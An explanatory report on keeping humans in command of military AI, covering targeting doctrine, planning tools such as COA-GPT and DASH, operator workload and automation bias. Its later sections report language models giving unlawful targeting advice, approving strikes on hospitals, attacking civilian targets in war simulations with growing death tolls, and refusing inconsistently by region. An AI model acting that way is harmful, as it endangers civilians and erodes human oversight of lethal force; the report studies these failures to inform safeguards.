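# Limits on Military AI: Decision Support, Human-Machine Teams and Drone Swarms Short of Autonomous Command

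## How an attack is decided, and where AI enters

Limits on military AI are the rules, policies and technical restrictions that keep people in charge of decisions that software could make or strongly shape. Armed forces want AI mainly for its speed. Software can sort through drone video, radio intercepts and satellite images far faster than analysts can, and in combat the side that finds the other first usually fires first. Many governments, officers and campaigners want people to keep command and the decision to kill. This report examines arrangements that try to meet both aims by letting machines sense, sort, coordinate and recommend at speed while people decide on lethal force and hold command.

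Such an arrangement allows several forms of AI. A decision-support system is software that sorts information or recommends actions for a person who decides. In human-machine teaming, people and machines share a military task, often with the machine proposing actions and the person approving them. A drone swarm is a group of drones that share information and divide tasks among themselves without a pilot for each. The arrangement rules out an AI commander, a system that sets objectives, allocates forces and issues orders without a person deciding each step.

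### Echelons and commander's intent

Armies already divide decisions among many people. Each level of command, or echelon, has a leader who directs a few smaller units and takes orders from the level above. The sizes and ranks below are American and come from the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), a short guide for members of Congress. For squads and platoons, the last column follows *ATP 3-21.8* (2024), the US Army's manual for infantry platoons.

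| Unit | Rough size | Leader | Typical decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squad | 4–12 | Sergeant | Where the squad moves, how it spreads its fire, when to call for mortars or artillery |
| Platoon | 16–50 | Lieutenant | How the squads support one another, where the machine guns and antitank missiles go |
| Company | 60–200 | Captain | Each platoon's task and position, when to ask the battalion for help |
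| Battalion | 400–1,000 | Lieutenant colonel | Which company attacks, defends or waits in reserve |
| Brigade | 4,000–4,700 | Colonel | What each battalion must achieve, who gets artillery and engineers |

A squad leader mostly decides in seconds about things in plain view, while a brigade commander decides hours or days ahead about places known only through reports and images. Companies and smaller units have no formal staff, as The Lightning Press' *Troop Leading Procedures (TLP)* explains, so the planning falls mainly on the leader. From battalion upward, staff officers work out courses of action (options for which forces do what, where and in what order), and the commander picks one. Several people in a brigade headquarters would therefore see a bad recommendation from software, but in a platoon perhaps only one tired lieutenant would.

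No order covers everything that happens in a fight, so commanders also issue a short statement, called the commander's intent, that gives the purpose of an operation and the situation that should exist when it ends. One example in the Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent Defined* is to block the enemy north of a certain road so that a friendly company can reach its objective unhindered. A platoon leader who knows this and finds the enemy slipping south by a farm track can move to the track without waiting for permission. The Army expects every leader in the platoon, down to the team leaders within a squad, to understand the mission two levels above their own, because radios can fail and superiors can be killed. The practice is much older than the manuals. In April 1864 Ulysses Grant told William Sherman which army to break up and what damage to do, and left the campaign plan to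 him.

A commander's intent gives subordinates freedom and sets limits on it, but it does not relieve anyone of responsibility. *ATP 3-21.8* holds the platoon leader responsible for everything the platoon does or fails to do, and the officers above remain accountable for the authority they delegate. Under the Army's definition of command and control, a properly designated commander exercises authority over assigned forces. Software can produce orders that fit a statement of intent, but a court-martial cannot try software. This is one reason armies that willingly delegate to young lieutenants hesitate to delegate to a program.

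### One vehicle near a village

The targeting cycle, or "kill chain", consists of finding a possible target, identifying it, tracking it, attacking it and assessing the result. Suppose a company's small drone films a pickup truck under some trees, 200 meters from a village.

First, a person or a program has to notice the truck. A soldier can watch the video for hours, or image-recognition software can scan it, mark anything shaped like a vehicle and alert the operator. Identifying the truck is harder, because it may carry a mortar crew or a family. Software can attach a label and a confidence score to the shape, and it can check one sensor against another. The US Department of Defense revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, under the new doctrine AI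 compares data from several platforms to corroborate what each has collected. Some targeting experts also hope for automated checks against public sites such as Google Maps, which would flag anomalies for a person to review; here, such a check might show that the trees stand in the yard of a clinic.

While people discuss the truck, software can keep the camera on it and have a second drone take over the tracking when the first runs low on power. The software can also rank the truck against other targets, list the weapons within range and suggest when to fire. A person then decides whether to attack. Who decides depends on the weapon and on the rules of engagement, the orders that set when troops may use force.

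After that decision, the weapon may need no further human input. The Switchblade 600 is an American loitering munition, a drone that circles until it dives onto a target and explodes. Early versions could pursue a selected target even after losing the data link, though operators still piloted them for most of the flight, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an article in the law and security journal Just Security. Finally, software can compare images from before and after the strike to estimate whether the truck is out of action. A wrong estimate can lead to a second strike that hits the wreck and the villagers who have run out to it.

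AI can now contribute to every one of these steps, and American policy allows this for most of them. Under the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, a weapon can automate functions such as acquiring, tracking and identifying potential targets, pointing them out to operators, prioritizing selected targets, timing the shot and guiding the final approach to the target without counting as autonomous. The operator must still choose which target or group of targets to engage.

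That choice carries legal duties. International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, applies to attacks with autonomous weapons as it does to any others, and Anews, a Turkish news outlet, listed three of its demands in a November 2026 explainer:

- Distinction: attackers must tell combatants from civilians. For the truck, the label "pickup, 94%" does not settle this, since fighters and farmers drive the same model.
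- Proportionality: attackers must avoid civilian harm that is excessive beside the military advantage they expect. Someone has to weigh a mortar crew against the people who may be in the nearest houses.
- Precautions: attackers must take feasible steps to protect civilians, such as looking again, choosing a smaller warhead or waiting until the truck drives off.

AI can help meet these duties, for example by doing the map check, a precaution that a hurried staff might skip. Speed can also make them harder to meet, because waiting is sometimes the best precaution. Proportionality is the hardest of the three to hand over to AI. It requires comparing things that have no common unit, and the value of destroying one mortar depends on the commander's plan for the day. The UN human rights office has questioned whether machines can make such assessments at all.

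### How much freedom a weapon has

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 classifies weapons mainly by what the operator does. Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. A missile that guides itself to a tank after a soldier has locked it on is semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its guidance.

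Popular debate instead describes human control in terms of a loop. A person in the loop must approve each attack, a person on the loop watches and can stop it, and when humans are out of the loop, nobody can intervene in time. A Congressional Research Service *Defense Primer* (2026) on autonomous weapons pairs "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" with supervised ones and "out of the loop" with full autonomy. These pairings are only approximate, because the Directive counts a supervised weapon as a kind of autonomous weapon, since it picks and attacks its target unless somebody objects.

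With a human in the loop, an officer chooses a particular truck and the munition may hit only that truck. With a human on the loop, the munition picks out the truck by itself and the officer has perhaps ten seconds to call off the attack. With a human out of the loop, the munition flies beyond radio range with instructions to attack any military vehicle in a certain valley, and the officer learns afterwards what it hit.

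The Department uses "specific target group" to mean a discrete group, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, and expressly excludes a general class, such as all tanks of a given model. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm against a tank formation that aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to hide by the time the drones arrive. The Directive's text does not make clear whether drones that then hunt for single tanks in the area are still attacking the group the operator selected. On a strict reading they are not, because nobody has confirmed that these tanks belonged to that formation.

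From the early 1990s, before modern AI, Israel's Harpy drone could detect, attack and destroy enemy radar emitters, which arguably makes it an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. A working radar gives off a signal that a fairly simple sensor can home in on, so the drone did not need to interpret a scene. Recognizing a silent truck among other trucks is much harder, and AI has widened the range of possible targets by helping weapons do this kind of recognition. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, a munition that Russia deployed in February 2025, as autonomous. It can reportedly use AI to perceive, select and engage targets without an operator, even where jamming cuts off radio control.

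How autonomously a weapon operates depends on what its owners allow as well as what it can do. The American company Anduril sells a drone, the Altius, that can run an entire mission by itself, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator must make the final decision to engage. Design and standing procedure thus make it a semi-autonomous weapon. In Libya, a drone described by its maker as operator-controlled may have been used autonomously. The Turkish company STM states that a human operator fully performs the precision strikes of its Kargu-2, but a 2021 report to the UN Security Council described the drone's use in Libya without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts therefore called it fully autonomous, which STM disputes. Wreckage alone would not settle the dispute, because it would not show which mode the drone was flown in.

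The definitions here date from January 2023, and in June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update them. The Directive also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and it requires a senior review of some autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, this judgment means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it.

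### How much freedom a planning system has

Software increasingly gives advice on those decisions about how, when, where and why. But the Directive applies to weapons and expressly excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. A program that drafts a brigade's plan of attack does not fire weapons, so these definitions do not cover it.

The autonomy of a weapon and the autonomy of the system that plans its use can vary independently. A Harpy chooses which radar to strike, but human planners may have worked out the whole raid, from the launch time to the search area. In another case, software at a headquarters might decide which company advances on a village, where the drones search and which trucks go on the target list, while an officer approves every shot. No weapon there is autonomous and a human is in the loop, but the software has still decided where soldiers will risk their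 lives and which trucks the officer will consider. Rules about weapons can be strict and fully obeyed without covering these decisions.

Companies are already marketing such products. Scale AI, an American firm, uses the term "agentic warfare" for systems that would not only correlate information but also plan, test and execute actions in several steps. AI agents would propose courses of action to commanders at every echelon. It is unclear where such systems would fall in the Pentagon's categories, according to Just Security. Calling the output a proposal also settles little, because whether advice amounts to command depends on how freely the person can still refuse it.

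According to NDTV, the revised targeting doctrine envisions a shift from current practice, in which a human initiates actions, to systems in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. It states that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems, but warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing present systems, so this does not contradict the doctrine's account of future ones.

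An officer who starts an attack on the truck has to find a reason for it, whereas an officer who monitors has to find a reason to stop it before the time to intervene runs out. The doctrine keeps commanders responsible for "the priorities, effects, and timing" of attacks in their area, whatever automated tool they use. A planning system also recommends priorities and timing, so a commander who approves its proposals without scrutiny is responsible for choices made by somebody else's software.

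## AI advice for squads, platoons and headquarters

A commander who has no idea how a program reached its advice can only trust it or ignore it. Decision-support systems differ considerably, but *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), identifies six functions they share. They connect data from many sources in one store. They use that data to generate information for each user's job, such as a list of the artillery units most likely to run out of shells. Users can build their own displays from the data and share the data with other headquarters. The software also exchanges data directly with older military systems and automates much of the work of carrying out decisions. In the Maven Smart System, the best-known American example, an officer approves a target and the software sends the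 target data and the fire order to an artillery unit. By 2022, a team of 20 at the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps could do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003.

Advice on a whole operation takes more steps than advice on a target. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) divides planning into four steps: working out what the mission requires, drawing up courses of action, testing them in a wargame or simulation, and choosing one. The plans depend heavily on an estimate of what the enemy will do, so a mistake in that estimate carries into every later step. Suppose the intelligence staff reports an enemy tank company at the northern ford, but the tanks moved south during the night. The software offers three plans that all avoid the north. Nothing in the plans looks wrong, so the commander picks the best one and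 the brigade drives into the tanks.

### How COA-GPT writes a plan

COA-GPT (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) is experimental planning software from the US Army Research Laboratory. It is built around GPT-4 Turbo, a large language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce more text). A planner types in the mission and a description of the terrain. In the test, the mission was to cross a river from west to east, destroy all hostile forces and seize an objective on the far side, and the terrain description consisted of the river and the coordinates of four bridges. The software adds a list of every unit on both sides with its type and position, plus excerpts from military doctrine on maneuvers such as envelopment and flank attack.

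Within seconds the model returns several options, each with a name, a purpose and a map with arrows. The commander picks one and corrects it in ordinary language. One correction in the test told COA-GPT to send both friendly aviation units against the enemy's aviation unit. Once the commander approves a plan, the software runs it many times in a simulator, here a modified version of the video game StarCraft II, and scores it:

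score = 10 × (bridge crossings + enemy units destroyed) − 10 × (retreats across a bridge + friendly units lost)

This formula contains judgments that a commander might not share. Losing one more tank unit while destroying one more enemy unit leaves the score unchanged. A commander with reserves may accept that trade, but it may ruin one without them. The formula also leaves out civilians.

Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans with each version of the tool and ran each plan ten times. The best version, which included human corrections, scored above earlier AI methods and 3.4% below a human expert playing the same scenario. COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the expert or the earlier methods did, probably because it gave each unit a single order at the start, while they could steer their units throughout the fight. The enemy was easy to plan against because its ground units went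 to fixed positions at the crossings and its one aviation unit kept flying the same patrol.

The Army took a later version to Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California, from July 17 to 29, 2026. Leaders at several echelons could now draw on a shared map to show the software what they wanted, which should cause fewer misunderstandings than typed instructions. According to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), the platform could cut planning from days or hours to seconds, but the Army published no measurements with that announcement. In the 2024 experiment, only the drafting took seconds, and a final plan with the commander's corrections took a few minutes.

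Errors can enter such a system at any point. The unit list may be out of date, or a supply report may be missing. The model may invent a fact or miss a constraint that nobody gave it. The scoring may reward the wrong thing, as a formula that ignores civilians does. A map with clean arrows looks the same whether the data are ten minutes or ten hours old. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, an analysis of military risk, adds that people under time pressure can hardly verify the recommendations independently. The commander at the river can reject all three plans, but will probably not think of a fourth.

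### Tools for squads and platoons

A platoon leader under fire needs small pieces of advice rather than a choice of three named plans drawn as arrows on a map. A useful tool might mark where a drone has seen movement, suggest a route that stays out of the open, or warn that the second squad is low on ammunition. Soldiers can often check this advice themselves, for example by looking at the hedge where the marker is. They lose that advantage when the marker is behind a hill and they must decide at once. Staff at a brigade headquarters can't look at the whole battlefield, but they usually have some hours to question a plan.

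Many American tools for small units run on the Android Tactical Assault Kit (ATAK), a map application for handheld devices. *Army researchers turn battlefield data into decision dominance tool for NGC2* (Lafontaine, 2025) describes one such set of applications, Project Odin, which tracks unit locations, sensor coverage, fuel, ammunition, weather and terrain. Its developers designed it more for commanders and their staffs than for squad leaders. In July 2025 they were still developing a feature that would continually compare the plan with live data and recommend changes.

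The larger program is Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which replaces the Army's separate systems for artillery, supply and airspace with shared data. The Army declared it ready for wider use in July 2026 and promises apps and AI for every echelon "from Soldier to Corps" (U.S. Army, *Army leaders*, 2026). At Fort Irwin that July, a small-unit leader followed his unit's advance on an NGC2 device, Army Times reported in *Army's new battlefield command system ready to scale*. Major General Patrick Ellis, whose 4th Infantry Division tested the system, called it "functional but not optimized".

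A platoon can also act on AI advice without having any AI of its own. The Washington Times (2025) reported that in December 2025 Ellis's division held a test in which a line of towed cannons was to receive fire orders at platoon level directly from division headquarters. The division had also trained AI models to search sensor data and nominate targets, and a commander decided whether to order fire. Gun crews in such a chain see only the order, so they would have to trust that someone above them had checked what the software proposed.

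Much of the AI stays at headquarters because the computers are there. In *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025), Colonel Chris Anderson, who manages data and AI projects for the Army, says storage and computing power are almost unlimited at the strategic level but "an entirely different story" at the foxhole. A squad can carry a small model on a handheld device or reach a large one by radio, but the enemy can jam the radio link. U.S. Army's *Harnessing AI for the future* describes a "model armory" the Army is working on to supply models for everything from data centers to frontline devices. The software also has to be simple enough for soldiers to use under fire, and late data or inaccurate outputs could be deadly, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026).

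There is little measured evidence that these tools help a squad. The Army's accounts describe devices and quote satisfied officers, but do not report whether squads with the tools found the enemy sooner, fired at fewer wrong targets or lost fewer soldiers than squads without them.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

There is more quantitative evidence on headquarters tools, and the most quoted figures come from the US Air Force. In 2025 it began a series of experiments in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software teams work beside battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation, and build tools for one narrow part of the job. Henley (2025) reported on the first experiment in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*.

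The DASH 2 experiment in August 2025 tested AI tools for matching weapons to targets. Six company teams and one military team first watched crews work without machine help, then built tools and tested them with the crews. The tools produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people working alone, according to *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Henley, 2025). The tools were about as accurate as people. One tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and a single change to its algorithm would have raised this above 90%.

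Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. No officer can read 300 ways to attack one target, so in practice the software would have to rank them and the officer would look at the first few. The ranking therefore matters more than the number of options. If 70% were valid, about 90 of the 300 would be unusable, and the officer would depend on the software to rank those low.

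In DASH 3, held in September 2025, seven teams worked with American, Canadian and British personnel on a harder task, developing whole courses of action for problems such as planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a drifting Navy ship. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. Henley (2026) reported in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the AI tools took less than a minute and that the best of them reached 97%. The organizers saw no hallucinations, the false or irrelevant outputs that language models are prone to produce.

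These figures compare typical human work with the best of several AI tools. The Air Force did not publish a validity rate for the other tools or for the best human team. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, told Breaking Defense for *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* that the winning tool's developers had cleaned up the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and rewritten the text in the briefing package so that their software could read it. A headquarters in combat would get reports in whatever form its units sent them.

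The human participants were working outside their usual jobs. The organizers gave them unfamiliar problems, about 20 pages of background to remember and one hour to work under deliberate pressure. Most had trained for air operations, and one enlisted participant with two years' training had no experience of electronic warfare. They also worked with unclassified approximations of the systems they knew. Many forgot or misremembered details from the briefing, while the best tools never did this. That is an advantage of software, since staffs in war also face new problems without sleep. But the 48% does not measure how well an experienced staff does its ordinary work.

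The simulation could not fully include weather, so people added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action was only one of 13 steps toward an executable plan. "Viable and tactically valid" means only that an option could work, not that it was the best one or that it would have survived an enemy who reacted to it.

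The Air Force has since begun to join the steps. In May 2026 it ran an experiment in which one AI tool identified objects, a second matched weapons to them and a third wrote courses of action. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and could now finish five or six in that time. Analysis of the data was still under way when DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reported this. Errors can also accumulate when tools are joined. If each of three tools were right 90% of the time, and their mistakes were unrelated, all three would be right only about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The latest DASH experiment added changes to the rules of engagement during the scenario, but Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gave no performance figures for it.

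### An air assault brigade and a staff college

Soldiers preparing for a ground battle took a less favorable view of AI planning. In April 2026 the 3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team of the 101st Airborne Division fought a mock war against a live opposing force at Fort Polk, Louisiana. The brigade had spent a year bringing language models into its staff work, training them on military doctrine and giving each staff section its own bots. Its commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, still did not use them to develop courses of action. According to Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning*, he told reporters that language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space" and that planning an operation takes a skilled staff.

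The brigade used AI heavily for almost everything around that decision. Within half an hour of receiving orders from division, the staff could send its battalions a warning order, the early notice that lets them start preparing. AI also processed more than 25,000 short reports from drones and other sources in ten days. Battalions finished their defensive orders 72 hours ahead, which gave them time to lay obstacles and rehearse. Bell said the defense held, although the opposing force launched three simulated chemical attacks and sent robots to breach it. He thought AI could help test a course of action once people had written it.

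Bell was giving a commander's judgment, and no second brigade fought the same battle with AI-written plans for comparison. But his complaint about terrain has some support. In a test of nine language models on historical battles, described below, every model made worse tactical decisions in cities and in mountains or forest than in open country. COA-GPT avoided much of this difficulty because its terrain description consisted of a river and four bridges.

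The Fort Polk and DASH 3 results can both be right. The DASH tools' makers had built them for the task at hand, which was to work out fuel, timing, routes and which aircraft could carry what. Bell's staff had adapted general language models and needed to know what a defender behind a ridge could see. His officers were also doing work they had trained for, unlike many of the DASH 3 participants in Las Vegas. Judging AI planning in general from either case would probably be misleading.

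*Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley, 2026) describes an experiment at the US Army Command and General Staff College that compared 14 students working by ordinary methods with two students using AI agents. The students carried out mission analysis, the step in which a staff establishes its tasks, its resources, the terrain and the enemy's likely behavior before anyone writes courses of action. One AI agent read the orders and listed tasks and shortages, another specialized in intelligence, a third combined their work, and a fourth turned the results into a briefing. The models were equivalent to OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

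The larger group took five to five and a half hours, or about 70 hours of human work in total. The pair took two hours, including one to set up the agents, or four hours of work in total. Weist and Kepley rated the AI briefing as 60% equivalent to the human one, or 90% without the slides that relied on graphics. The AI wrote clearer mission statements than the students, but it could not draw the maps and could describe obstacles and enemy positions only in words. Its intelligence section scored 30% with graphics counted.

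The AI briefing also lacked risk assessments, because nobody had told the agents to include them. A human staff might forget them too, but 14 people have more chances to notice the omission. The rating measures how closely the AI's work resembled the students', so a correct insight that all 14 had missed would lower the AI's score. With one trial on one scenario, the experiment supports using AI for a quick first draft, but it does not show whether a commander would have made a better decision with AI.

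Weist and Kepley acknowledge the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, but think training and human review can contain it. They also worry about losing the arguments officers have over a draft, which reveal when the intelligence and supply sections have made incompatible assumptions. If software writes a smooth document instead, officers may not discover the conflict until the operation has begun.

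### Advice that breaks the law

A course of action can be quick and workable but still illegal. None of the experiments above reported whether the machines' plans complied with the laws of war. Two other studies have tested language models on this directly, but not the versions that armed forces have adapted.

The newer study, *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested nine models in January and February 2026. It used 136 scenarios drawn from conflicts since 1945, with countries and places disguised. The scenarios contained legal problems such as human shields, protected cultural sites and military targets beside hospitals. The compliance score is the share of these problems in which the model recommended a lawful action.

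| Model | Where it ran | Compliance | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Cloud | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Cloud | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Cloud | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Cloud | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Cloud | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Cloud | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Laptop | 38.5% | 0.7% |
| Phi-3 Mini | Laptop | 35.0% | 1.5% |
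| Llama 3.2 3B | Laptop | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Even the best model gave unlawful advice on about one legal problem in twelve. Disproportionate force accounted for 38% of all violations, and attacks on protected sites for 27%. The large commercial models mostly went wrong in close cases, for example by misjudging proportionality when several military aims competed. The small models often approved strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that these were protected. Models that identified a legal constraint generally complied with it, so most violations came from failing to identify one. A fairly simple remedy might therefore help, such as making the software list every protected site near a target before it proposes anything. Li and colleagues also found that models that reasoned explicitly before answering committed fewer violations.

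The small models matter most for squads because they could run without a radio link. Li and colleagues tested them on a gaming laptop, which is more than a rifleman carries. Answers took about half a minute on average, but the researchers thought a tactical emergency allows only five seconds. They then compressed the models by storing their internal numbers less precisely, a common way to fit a model onto a small device. At the strongest compression, answers still took 17 to 20 seconds, and compliance fell to between 7.5% and 14.5%. The tests covered written tactical advice, not programs that only mark vehicles in drone video.

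Refusals offered little protection. The commercial cloud models all refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any from the post-Soviet region, where the violence was just as bad. A headquarters that relied on such a model might get answers in one theater and refusals in another.

Experts in military law wrote the grading checklists, but three of the models being graded (GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2) applied them. The gap between large and small models is too wide for this overlap to explain, but differences of a few points near the top may mean little.

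An older study, *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), looked at what happens over a series of decisions. Drinkall used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 to play the leaders of six invented countries in an air conflict. Each of the 90 simulations lasted 14 turns, with three actions per country per turn. The 30 available actions ranged from diplomacy to strikes on air bases, power stations and hospitals.

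Every model attacked purely civilian targets in some simulations: Gemini 2.5 in about a sixth of them, GPT-4o in a third and Llama 3.1 in two thirds. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. Each simulation involved about 250 actions, so these strikes were a small share of the total, but a single one could be an attack on a refugee camp. The choice of model mattered far more than the region where Drinkall set the crisis.

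The expected number of civilian deaths per strike also grew as the crisis went on, from an average of 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Drinkall used past attacks to estimate the deaths for each civilian or dual-use target, such as a bridge or a railway station. Real planning involves many rounds of revision, and a staff that tested a planning tool one question at a time could miss this increase.

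Drinkall warns against reading the results as predictions. Half of the available actions were strikes, which may have pushed the models toward violence, and the study had no human players for comparison. The models also acted for whole countries, so they were closer to AI commanders than to advisers whose plans an officer can reject. The study provides better evidence that models differ and that their behavior can worsen over time than it does of how often a military AI adviser would propose a war crime.

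### Which tasks suit the software

Given these results, a commander has to decide which parts of the work to hand over to AI. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making*, published in April 2025, suggests considering the scope of the task, the data behind the system and how people will use it. The scope should be clear, and conditions should resemble those in which the system was trained. Predictions based on physical laws are far safer than predictions of human behavior. Software can calculate how much fuel a convoy needs to reach a village, but it can't predict with certainty whether the enemy will defend the village, however much data it has.

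Supplying artillery with shells looks like a good candidate by this standard. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose a system that would forecast demand from the planned targets, check stocks, draft the order and plan delivery routes, much as parcel companies do. They see data as the main obstacle. Much of what the software would need is in individual units' spreadsheets and slides, and artillery units' supply reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Software that accepts a bad report will plan the convoy around the wrong number of shells, an error a planner could correct by phoning the battery.

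Data on war are scarce, and enemies try to corrupt them with decoys and false signals. The CSET report also warns that language models can present wrong information confidently and invent reasons for it. It recommends that commanders decide in advance when and where a unit may use a system, that operators of lethal systems pass formal examinations, and that units regularly renew their certification. Each unit would also have an officer responsible for AI, who would record its errors much as safety officers record accidents. These measures would have helped in some of the cases above. With a record of the missing risk assessments at the staff college, for example, the next team would have known to ask for them.

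Certification becomes harder when the software acts over many steps. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network and promised to test it rigorously. Its AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 testing practices and found that they rest on eight assumptions, all of which such agents weaken. Testers normally try a sample of situations and infer how the system will behave in the rest. But an agent chooses its own sources and tools, and each output becomes the input for the next step, so a small early variation can lead to situations no one tested.

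An agent with a memory also changes as it is used. If a brigade certified one in March, by June its memory might hold three months of reports and officers' corrections. The March test results would then no longer describe the system in use, even if nobody had altered the software. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend certifying narrower claims, such as that an agent stays within a defined mission or cannot take certain actions, and setting conditions under which the test results expire. They did not assess how well a person can supervise such an agent, because that requires experiments on people as well as the machine.

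## Human approval in human-machine teams: what it costs and what it catches

The number of mistakes a human approver catches depends partly on what the approver sees. Suppose the officer deciding about the truck near the village gets a still photograph, the label "military vehicle, 94%" and two buttons. The officer can reject an obvious mistake, such as a tractor labeled as a military vehicle, but can't learn who is in the truck. Ten minutes of video might show a family loading furniture into it.

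The officer also needs evidence that did not come from the same software. A patrol within sight of the truck could report by radio. A second program analyzing the same video adds less, since a shadow that misled the first may mislead the second. Twenty seconds is enough to look at a photograph, but calling the patrol may take five minutes.

If an officer in the loop is distracted and does nothing, the truck drives off. An officer on the loop holds only a veto, so the same distraction lets the software destroy the truck. Officers can also approve a whole list of targets with one click. An army could describe any of these arrangements as human oversight.

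### Twenty drones and one operator

In a hypothetical search, twenty drones each nominate a target every ten minutes, so two nominations arrive per minute. At 40 seconds per review, a single operator would need 80 seconds to review each minute's nominations, or 133% of the time available.

| Arrangement | Workload per operator | Attention per target | What happens to the excess |
|---|---|---|---|
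| One operator approves each target | 133% | 40 seconds | The queue grows by 30 targets an hour |
| Two operators share the targets | 67% | 40 seconds | There is none |
| One operator approves lists of 20 | 20% | 6 seconds | There is none |
| One operator has a minute to veto each target | 100% | 40 seconds or none | The software attacks about 30 targets an hour that nobody has reviewed |

With one operator, a target nominated at the end of the first hour waits 20 minutes for review, and by then a vehicle may well have moved. Two operators can keep up, although some nominations will arrive in bunches and have to wait. If the gaps between nominations and the review times vary at random, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about half a minute.

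Batch approval clears the queue by having the operator approve a list of targets instead of each one separately. Suppose the software marks 20 new targets on a map every ten minutes, and the operator studies the map for two minutes and approves them all with one click. At six seconds per target, the operator can judge little more than whether the list looks plausible. If 95% of nominations are correct and the errors are independent, a list contains one wrong target on average, and 64% of lists contain at least one. The operator has still formally selected every target, so a rule that requires only human selection would allow batch approval.

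A shortage of operators is harder to notice when they can only veto strikes than when they must approve each one. If every strike needs approval, targets that operators have no time to review are not attacked, and a commander will notice. With a veto, the software attacks those targets anyway, so the shortage shows up only in wrong strikes, and only if someone investigates them.

A commander with one operator could also cut each review to 20 seconds, which lowers the workload to 67% but halves the attention each target gets. Having the software nominate only targets with a higher confidence score would shorten the queue, but it would also discard some real targets, and the operator would never learn which ones.

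### Trusting the machine too much or too little

The example assumes that 40 seconds of attention is of some use, but automation bias can make it useless. People with this bias act on a machine's wrong advice, or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice when it is better than one's own judgment. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

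In the best-known experiment on military tasks, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

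In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge seems to make people overconfident in AI. But the experiment randomized whether the advice was correct, so many of these changes were improvements, and the percentages don't measure how often the advice misled people.

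In May 2025 the researchers gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. When only trials with wrong advice were counted, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, knowledge of AI and skill at the task.

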